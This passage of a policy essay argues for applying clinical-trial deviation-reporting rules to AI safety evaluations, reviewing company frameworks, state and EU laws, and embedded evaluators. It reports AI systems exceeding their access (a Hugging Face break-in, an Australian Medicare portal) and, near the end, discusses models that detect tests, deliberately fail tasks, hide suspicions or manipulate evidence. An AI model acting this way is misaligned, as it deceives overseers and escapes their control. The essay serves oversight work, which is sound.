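They also describe a problem with Anthropic's earlier policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could require the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare it. Developers have a similar incentive not to report deviations if they must repeat a test or delay a release whenever they admit one.

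About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic says this review concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could find that a risk report came out late but would not normally assess the quality of the tests. Even a broader review is limited by what the company provides. For a review in October 2025, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, but not free access to the company's systems.

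Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make fewer promises about breaches. OpenAI says in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that employees can raise concerns about violations and that it will track and investigate possible noncompliance, but it does not promise to tell anyone outside the company. Google DeepMind says in its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. If a faulty test failed to reveal that ability, Google DeepMind would have no reason to contact anyone.

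### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of AI developers' safety promises enforceable. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a certain size must write, publish and follow a safety framework. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

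Departing from a test plan can therefore be illegal in California if the plan is part of the developer's framework, but the law does not require the developer to report the departure. When it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could violate this rule if its system card claimed ten attempts when the staff had allowed three, but it might not if the card omitted the number of attempts.

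SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering one, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The open internet connections in Irregular's tests would probably not count, because nobody was hurt and the models apparently did not deceive the companies.

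Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must give employees an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers and violations of the law.

SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company can be fined for breaking the commitments it makes in them. Anthropic covers its duties under the law in a separate compliance framework instead of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company, including that the compliance framework is weaker and "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If Calvin is right, Anthropic could break a promise about internal models in its stricter, voluntary policy without violating the framework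 that California enforces.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The attorney general said the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accused OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Because these allegations concern incidents and the company's culture, we may learn little from the case about how a court would treat a departure from a test plan.

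New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the Californian law but has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that a safety incident has occurred. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could find departures that the developer didn't report if the audit includes the testing records and there is a written plan to compare them with.

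### The European Union's code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the largest models. It requires them to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols" and to document their adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Act does not require them to report each departure from an evaluation plan.

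A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Signatories write a safety framework and assess at least once a year whether they have followed it. The assessment must cover any failures to follow it and the reasons for them. Of the duties described here, this is the most like a deviation report. But it compares the company's conduct with its framework, so it has the same gap as SB 53 when the framework gives no details about the tests.

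Under the code, a company that puts a model on the market also sends the AI Office a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples may be enough to expose a fault that affects every run, such as a missing tool, but they are unlikely to expose a rare one. If only one run in 23,500 is affected, as in Anthropic's review of its hacking tests, five random samples will include an affected run about once in 4,700 evaluations.

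The main differences between the three regimes that cover incident reporting are these.

| | Departures from the developer's own plan | Who hears about incidents, and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Illegal if the plan is in the published framework; no duty to report them | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
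| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar to California | The state, 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and code | Signatories assess breaches of their framework at least yearly | AI Office, without undue delay; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### The Australian Medicare portal

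One case from 2026 shows how long a report can take when no short deadline applies. In June, an OpenAI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

This was an incident, not a deviation from an evaluation protocol, so only its timing is relevant here. If OpenAI had been subject to the seven-day rule for reporting serious breaches in clinical trials, and had learned of the access on 31 August, its report would have been due by 7 September. It was therefore at least three days late by that standard, and more than a month late if it learned of the access at the start of August. The rule would not have shortened the delay before OpenAI became aware of the access.

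### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

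Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

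Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so these terms seem to result from hard bargaining.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at this level and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

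On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR and three organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). Depending on the assessment, they may receive training checkpoints, source code, evaluation data and access to staff. The table combines ITPro's account of their work with the limits described in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

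| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff to make available |
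| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Transluce is the most likely to notice a badly run test. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment evaluations. They want to know how well these tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring. But reviewing the quality of tests is different from checking whether staff followed a plan when running them. The review also would not cover a test of the model's ability to break into networks.

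OpenAI's terms disappointed many researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked the pilot to the White House accord without mentioning the stronger pledge of 12 September. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still expand access.

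Outside reviewers given more access may still have too much material to read. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A clinical monitor who can't read every patient's notes can choose some to read herself. The six METR employees at Anthropic will also have to choose which logs to read, and their choice will be more useful if a written plan specifies what each log should contain.

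Redactions create another difficulty. On 5 November, METR published a separate report, based on internal data and staff interviews, which concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. Those are legitimate concerns, but readers have to take more of the report on trust. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would report on where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

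Embedded evaluators are partly like clinical auditors and partly like inspectors. The developer chooses them and negotiates their access, as a sponsor does with an auditor. But METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, whereas regulators do not routinely see a sponsor's audit reports. None of the evaluators has an inspector's legal power to demand records or arrive uninvited, and for now developers can still change the terms. Amodei called on 30 November for legislation that would make independent testing, audits and embedded evaluators compulsory, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

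### AI duties beside clinical ones

The clinical column below describes the rules for drug trials, some of which are law and some guidance. In the AI column, the label in brackets shows how binding each duty is.

| | Clinical trials | AI evaluations today |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | A protocol, which an ethics committee approves before anyone enrols | A published safety framework (law for large developers in California); no outside approval of the plan for each test |
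| Log of all departures | The hospital records every deviation | No general duty; Anthropic said in 2024 that it tracks gaps in elicitation (internal rule) |
| Grading | Important deviations; serious breaches in the EU and UK | Anthropic separates substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk (voluntary promise); the laws grade incidents, not test deviations |
| Deadline | Seven days for a serious breach in the EU and UK | None for a test deviation; for incidents, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York from 2027 (law), or 2 to 15 days under the EU code (voluntary promise) |
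| Outside recipient | Regulators and ethics committees | None for a test deviation; state authorities or the EU AI Office for incidents (law) |
| Independent source records | Medical notes, laboratory results and pharmacy records, which monitors and inspectors can compare | Test logs, which the developer or its contractor holds; a few samples go to the AI Office under the EU code, and METR has broad access at Anthropic (voluntary promises) |
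| Inspection | Regulators can inspect hospitals, sponsors and contractors | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself (law); annual audits in Illinois from 2028 (law); embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI (voluntary promise) |

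## Applying the clinical rules to AI evaluations, rule by rule

The argument for copying the clinical rules in AI evaluations has four premises:

1. A test result means something only in relation to the procedure that produced it.
2. People who run a test often gain by keeping quiet about departures from the procedure.
3. Records, reports to outsiders and inspections make it harder to keep quiet.
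4. The conditions that let these measures work in drug trials exist in AI testing, or somebody could create them.

### How good is the evidence?

An evaluation's result depends on its procedure. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, gives a model laboratory problems to solve. OpenAI ran it on its models o1 and the newer o3 in a format where the model picks one answer per question. Both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format it recommends, where a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards,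 so nobody had departed from a plan. But an unreported switch between the two formats would have misled readers about how the models compared.

There is less evidence that AI developers keep quiet about departures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, cites two cases from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. These cases show that companies sometimes hide bad results, but not how often. Developers also have a reason to be open, since a fault that a newspaper uncovers does more damage than one the company announces. In 2024, Anthropic published shortfalls in its testing that no outsider had found. Developers benefit from silence mainly when discovery is unlikely, as it is for a shortened test that only their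 own staff know about.

The experiments with monitoring visits suggest that records and inspections make it harder to leave problems unreported, but not that finding problems prevents harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also warns that outside checks can fail badly, as audits did at Enron and Wirecard. Such failures are more likely when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients.

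The premise about conditions is the least certain. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists what has made drug approval workable, but it is about a system in which a regulator requires tests and can then refuse to let a company sell the product. Deviation reporting needs less than that, as the last column of this table suggests.

| Condition in drug regulation | Position in AI | Does deviation reporting need it? |
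|---|---|---|
| The regulator can identify the product | Hard, because developers keep changing models and other companies build on them | Only for the version under test |
| The regulator can identify the companies | Fairly easy for the largest developers | Yes |
| Tests can measure the known risks | Often poor | No, only a written procedure |
| The regulator knows that a test is taking place | Usually only if the developer reveals it | Yes |
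| The regulator can see that a product is in development | Hard for models that a company uses only internally | Only to find tests that nobody ran |
| The number of companies is manageable | Yes, for the most capable models | Helpful |

The main obstacle for AI versions of the clinical rules is that outsiders may not know about a test. A drug trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and a register, so a sponsor can hardly run one in secret. But an AI developer could run the same test three times in a weekend and publish the lowest score.

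### Write the protocol first

In an AI version of this rule, the team would save a dated evaluation protocol and give a copy to someone outside the company before the first run that counts. A developer that wants to keep its protocol secret could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. When the developer later releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and check whether the protocol has changed. If developers also registered each test, a registered test with no published result would be easy to notice.

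Developers object that tests change too quickly to be specified in advance. Anthropic gave this reason in 2024 when it stopped specifying its own. In February 2026, it wrote that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that would decide whether a model had passed a threshold.

This is a good reason not to fix a test a year ahead, but a protocol only has to stay the same from the first scored run to the last, which may be a few days. Testers can experiment before the first scored run. One of the sample texts McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers describes such a period, in which testers try their methods on a subset of the tasks, read the transcripts for spurious failures, and adjust the prompts and tools. If better tasks arrive the following week, the team can write a new protocol without needing a board's approval.

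The protocol can also set minimums, such as ten attempts and two weeks of elicitation, so that staff who do more have not deviated. Extra elicitation seldom makes a dangerous model look safe. But removing a model's safeguards can make it look safer than it is, because the additional training can damage its abilities. McCaslin and colleagues mention two tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them. The protocol should therefore require tests of both versions.

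The threshold is the part of the plan that most needs an early date. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state whether they decided before or after the test what a score would mean. Reed and colleagues checked the reports on three models from spring 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and found that none specified concretely which results would have refuted its conclusions.

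### Log every departure

Under the second rule, the team would log each departure from the protocol, however small. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers already produce their reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and that the teams that run and review the tests work under intense time pressure. Filling out a form for every faulty run would add to that pressure, since an evaluation can have tens of thousands of runs.

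Much of the deviation reporting for an AI evaluation can be automated. The test takes its settings from a file, so a program can compare them with the protocol and write the log entry. The log also needs only one entry for each cause, so a wrong setting that affects 40 tasks is recorded as one deviation with 40 affected tasks.

A program can't detect some departures from the protocol, such as a reviewer skimming transcripts they were supposed to read, or the team giving up on a promising way of prompting the model because the release date was close. Staff have to record these themselves, and they have more reason to leave them out than any others. The log will therefore be more reliable for budgets and numbers of attempts than for the quality of elicitation.

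McCaslin and colleagues tried to keep their standard from adding significant work to a rigorous evaluation. They wrote sample answers for an invented test and found that many criteria took only a few sentences. That is encouraging, although reconstructing a real test is harder.

### Name the important deviations in advance

The FDA recommends the single term "important" for deviations that people have called major, critical or significant. AI developers could adopt it before they also start using several terms for the same thing. Each protocol would list the deviations that count as important in that test. For the fictitious hacking test, the list might include too few attempts and an open internet connection.

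One could object that nobody knows enough about the dangers of AI to write such a list. The ways a drug can go wrong are fairly familiar. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have standard ways to measure the damage. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with AI, where there may be no sound way to assign probabilities to the harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, similarly describes the modelling of AI risks as poor or non-existent.

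However, a list of important deviations covers problems with the measurement, so its author doesn't need to foresee every harm. Testers know that running a hacking test on a tenth of the planned budget weakens it, even if they don't know what criminals will do with the model. For deviations that nobody anticipated, the protocol can include a general rule: *a deviation is important if the least favourable assumption about the affected runs would put the score on the other side of the threshold.* Someone who did not run the test should apply the rule.

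The objection is right, but it concerns a different problem: which tests a developer chooses to run. If a developer never tests whether its model can deceive people, a perfect list of deviations from the hacking test's protocol will not reveal the omission.

### Tell someone outside within days

EU and British law distinguish serious breaches from important deviations. In an AI evaluation, a serious breach would be a deviation that is likely to reverse a conclusion about safety or that has put outsiders at risk. The developer would report it within seven days of becoming aware of it.

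Seven days may be too long for AI evaluations, because a developer might discover a fault on Monday and release the model on Thursday, whereas a drug company usually applies for approval months or years after a breach. The deadline should be seven days or the release, whichever comes first. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment, which would show readers whether anyone had time to find a fault.

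Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. A notice about a biological test could reveal which steps in making a weapon the model can help with, and a notice about a new model could help competitors. For published reports, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave out the sensitive details, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Deviation notices could work the same way. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies also share confidential information with financial auditors and potential buyers. Most notices would need to include few sensitive details anyway. For example, "40 tasks ran on a tenth of the planned budget" describes the fault without describing the tasks.

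Deciding who should receive the notice is harder, because AI testing has no ethics committee. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, because they doubt that governments can hire enough experts and keep pace with the industry. That may be the best arrangement for long technical reviews. But a notice of a serious deviation is short, and a private auditor who wants another contract has a reason not to act on it. Sending the notice to a public body as well would be safer, even if that body needs an auditor's help to understand it.

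### Keep records that an inspector can check

In one respect, AI evaluations are easier to inspect than drug trials. A doctor summarizes a visit from memory, often after the patient has left, whereas a computer can save everything a model reads, writes and does during a test, along with the settings and the time. With the complete log, an inspector can see exactly how many attempts the model had.

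Inspectors can also repeat part of the test. If the developer keeps the checkpoint, tasks and tools, an inspector can choose 30 tasks and rerun them. The answers will vary somewhat by chance, but a large difference in the success rate would need an explanation.

The weakness is that one company holds all the records. In the Leeds case, several separate sources could reveal the wrong dose. If an AI developer altered both its log and its report, the two would agree, and an inspector might have nothing else to compare them with. In February 2026, Anthropic planned to collect the logs of all its critical AI development activities in one place and have AI search them for problems. That would make inspection more thorough but would not prove the logs were genuine.

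Outsiders can hold some of the evidence. The developer could send the hash of each log to an outside body on the day of the run, which would reveal any later changes. If the developer rents its computers, the owner's usage records would show roughly how much computing the test used. If a contractor runs the test, as Irregular did for several developers, the contractor can keep its own copy of the logs. None of this would catch a developer that fabricated a log from the start, but unlike leaving a fault out of a report, fabrication takes planning and the cooperation of several employees.

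Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard the lowest level as the best current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. They found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, like any customer. METR's team at Anthropic has since received much broader access, but it is still an exception.

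### Publish the departures with the results

The system card would list every important deviation, with the score from the test as run and the score under other reasonable assumptions. It would also give the number of remaining deviations.

STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, comes close to requiring this. Its 28 criteria for tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge cover details such as the model version, the elicitation methods, the limits on computing and the number of runs. A developer must disclose any change to the testing or scoring method that the test's designer recommended. But a developer could satisfy that criterion without mentioning that it had departed from its own plan, so STREAM would need an additional criterion for such deviations.

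When Reed and colleagues compared the three reports with STREAM, eight of the 23 criteria they counted were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met. None of the reports met the remaining seven, which included full details of elicitation. All three came out before STREAM, so they show what developers omitted when they had no agreed list, and later reports may be better. OpenAI set a good example in its report by clearly explaining that it had changed a test called ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

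A developer that publishes its mistakes may look careless beside a competitor that publishes none. Brundage and colleagues describe this problem for safety in general, where careful developers pay more for their precautions while others can make similar claims at lower cost. A voluntary disclosure rule would therefore penalise the most honest developers, which is a reason to apply the rule to all large developers at once. Readers would also have to learn that a long list of mistakes can result from careful recording, as it can at a hospital.

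Concern about misuse justifies withholding some details, but rarely the fact that a deviation occurred. If the size of the computing budget is sensitive, the developer can report it as a fraction of the planned amount.

### An invented deviation record

The following test, model and record are illustrations. No developer uses this format as far as is publicly known, and no law requires it.

A developer tests whether its model can break into software. The test has 200 tasks, with one attempt at each, and the protocol sets the danger threshold at 50%, or 100 successes. Staff run the tasks in five batches of 40 but mistakenly give the last batch only a tenth of its planned computing budget.

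| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Protocol | A limit of 2 million tokens per task |
| What happened | The last 40 tasks had a limit of 200,000 tokens |
| Discovery | Day 3: a reviewer noticed that the last batch had cost far less than the others |
| Cause | An engineer reused a settings file from a practice run |
| Results by budget | Full budget: 76 successes in 160 tasks. Reduced budget: 10 successes in 40 tasks |
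| Score as run | 86 of 200 (43%) |
| Score without the 40 tasks | 76 of 160 (47.5%) |
| Score if all 40 count as solved | 116 of 200 (58%) |
| Important? | Yes, because the score could be on either side of 50% |
| Serious? | Uncertain until the rerun; the team reports it as a precaution |
| Immediate action | The release decision waits, and the team reruns all 40 tasks with the same checkpoint and the full budget |
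| Prevention | A program checks each batch's settings against the protocol before the batch starts |
| Outside notice | Day 4, to a government AI institute |
| Rerun | Day 6: 21 successes in 40 tasks |
| Final score | 97 of 200 (48.5%) |
| Entry in the system card | The mistake, the rerun, and the scores before and after it |

Without a record, the developer would probably publish 43%, well below the threshold. Leaving out the 40 tasks gives a fairer estimate of 47.5%, but only if those tasks are about as difficult as the others. If the last batch contained the easiest tasks, the model might have solved most of them with the full budget.

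The record also gives the score if the model had solved all 40, which is 58%. Nobody expects that result, since the model solved fewer than half of the others, but it is used to check whether the mistake could have changed the conclusion. If the model had solved 59 or fewer of the first 160 tasks, 40 more would have left the total below 100, and the developer could have reported the fault without a rerun.

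Assuming success in tasks that the model failed is cautious, even if it seems unfair, because the developer gains if the model seems unable to do them. In a drug trial, a cautious analyst may do the opposite and count a participant with a missing result as a treatment failure, because the sponsor gains if the drug seems to work. Underestimating the model is also the worse mistake, since the developer may then release a dangerous model, whereas overestimating it leads to a few days of rerunning the test or a safeguard that wasn't needed.

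The rerun replaces the assumption with a measurement. The model already has 76 successes, so it reaches the threshold if it solves at least 24 of the 40 tasks. If its chance of solving each one is 47.5%, as in the rest of the test, it has about an 8% chance of doing so. A reversal would then be unlikely. But nobody yet knows whether the last batch resembles the others, so the team has good reason to notify the institute before the rerun.

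Before repeating the batch, the team should decide that the new results will replace all 40 old ones, whatever the new scores are. Otherwise, it could keep repeating the batch until it got a score it liked.

In this example, the model solves 21 tasks and stays below the threshold. That resolves the question about the budget but doesn't prove the model is safe. With only 200 tasks, a score of 48.5% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the developer's leadership should treat the model as at the threshold.

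### No participants and no licence

Even if developers adopted all six rules, the rules would have a weaker justification than they do in medicine. According to the EMA text, the principles of good clinical practice come from the Declaration of Helsinki, which protects people who take part in medical research. A participant in the blood-pressure trial agreed to a particular plan. If the nurse gives her a blood test that is not in the protocol, the nurse has done something to her that she did not agree to, even if it does no harm.

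An AI test has no such participant, so the duty to report has to depend on the reliability of the result and the safety of outsiders. These reasons are enough to justify rules for important deviations, but they are weaker reasons for recording trivial ones, so logging every deviation makes sense only if software does most of the recording.

A drug company also needs a licence. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the power to require tests and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. The FDA checks how companies run their trials because it needs the results for its decision, and a company with more drugs in development has a strong reason to keep the agency's trust. *What does the FDA do?*, by the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, stresses that review before sale makes the manufacturer prove that a product is safe. An AI developer that hides a deviation doesn't risk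 a refusal, because its model generally doesn't need a regulator's approval.

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and recommended such a licence for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It wanted developers to prove their case before release, with third-party audits, but warned that the cost could favour large companies. *Certified Safe* (2024) also urges governments to consider approval seriously, after some preparatory steps. The AI Now Institute (2024) thought that the FDA's approach suited finished applications best and might face intractable problems with foundation models. A regulator can check whether a hospital's diagnostic program works because it has a definite use, but a general model has too many uses to check in the same way. Carpenter and Ezell add that many parties help develop and use an AI system, and that its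 risks may spread from one place to another.

These difficulties are serious for a licence, but mostly not for deviation reporting. An inspector can establish that a model had three attempts instead of ten without deciding whether the model is safe for every use. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* similarly expects record-keeping to make companies examine their own conduct and to give authorities something to enforce later. For example, a false statement in a system card is much easier to prove if the developer's own log contradicts it.

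Customers could supply some of the missing pressure to report deviations. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the models they buy, and that insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. A developer that hid a deviation would then risk losing contracts. This is a weaker threat than losing the right to sell at all, especially for a developer with few government customers.

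### Who would inspect, and what if the model notices?

When Anthropic promised outside reviews of its risk reports in February 2026, it said there were "no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. They propose a programme to accredit auditors and a non-profit body that would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

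Public inspectors would also need proper funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares the task with civil aviation, whose British regulator has more than 1,000 staff and an income of £140 million. An AI inspectorate that checked only deviations could start much smaller, because about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, whereas Study 3014 had more than 1,800 doctors to inspect. The difficulty would be finding inspectors who understand the tests and neither work for those companies nor hope to.

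Unlike a drug, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and even a good inspector could miss this. The model might refuse a dangerous request that it would carry out for a customer, or deliberately fail a task. Anthropic acknowledged in its February policy that models might increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

If a model suspected a test and changed its behavior, the result would be wrong even if staff followed the protocol exactly and kept a complete log, and they would have no deviation to report. Developers can reduce this risk by including a check in the protocol, such as searching the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or comparing the result with its behavior on tasks that look like ordinary work. Skipping the check would then be an important deviation. But a model that conceals its suspicions could still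 pass the check.

Models could also affect the records. Developers already use models to write code and read logs, and Anthropic expects that they may eventually do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments. It warns that key evidence could then be suspect because the models might have manipulated it. A developer can protect part of the evidence by having separate software record the test and store the log where the model cannot change it.
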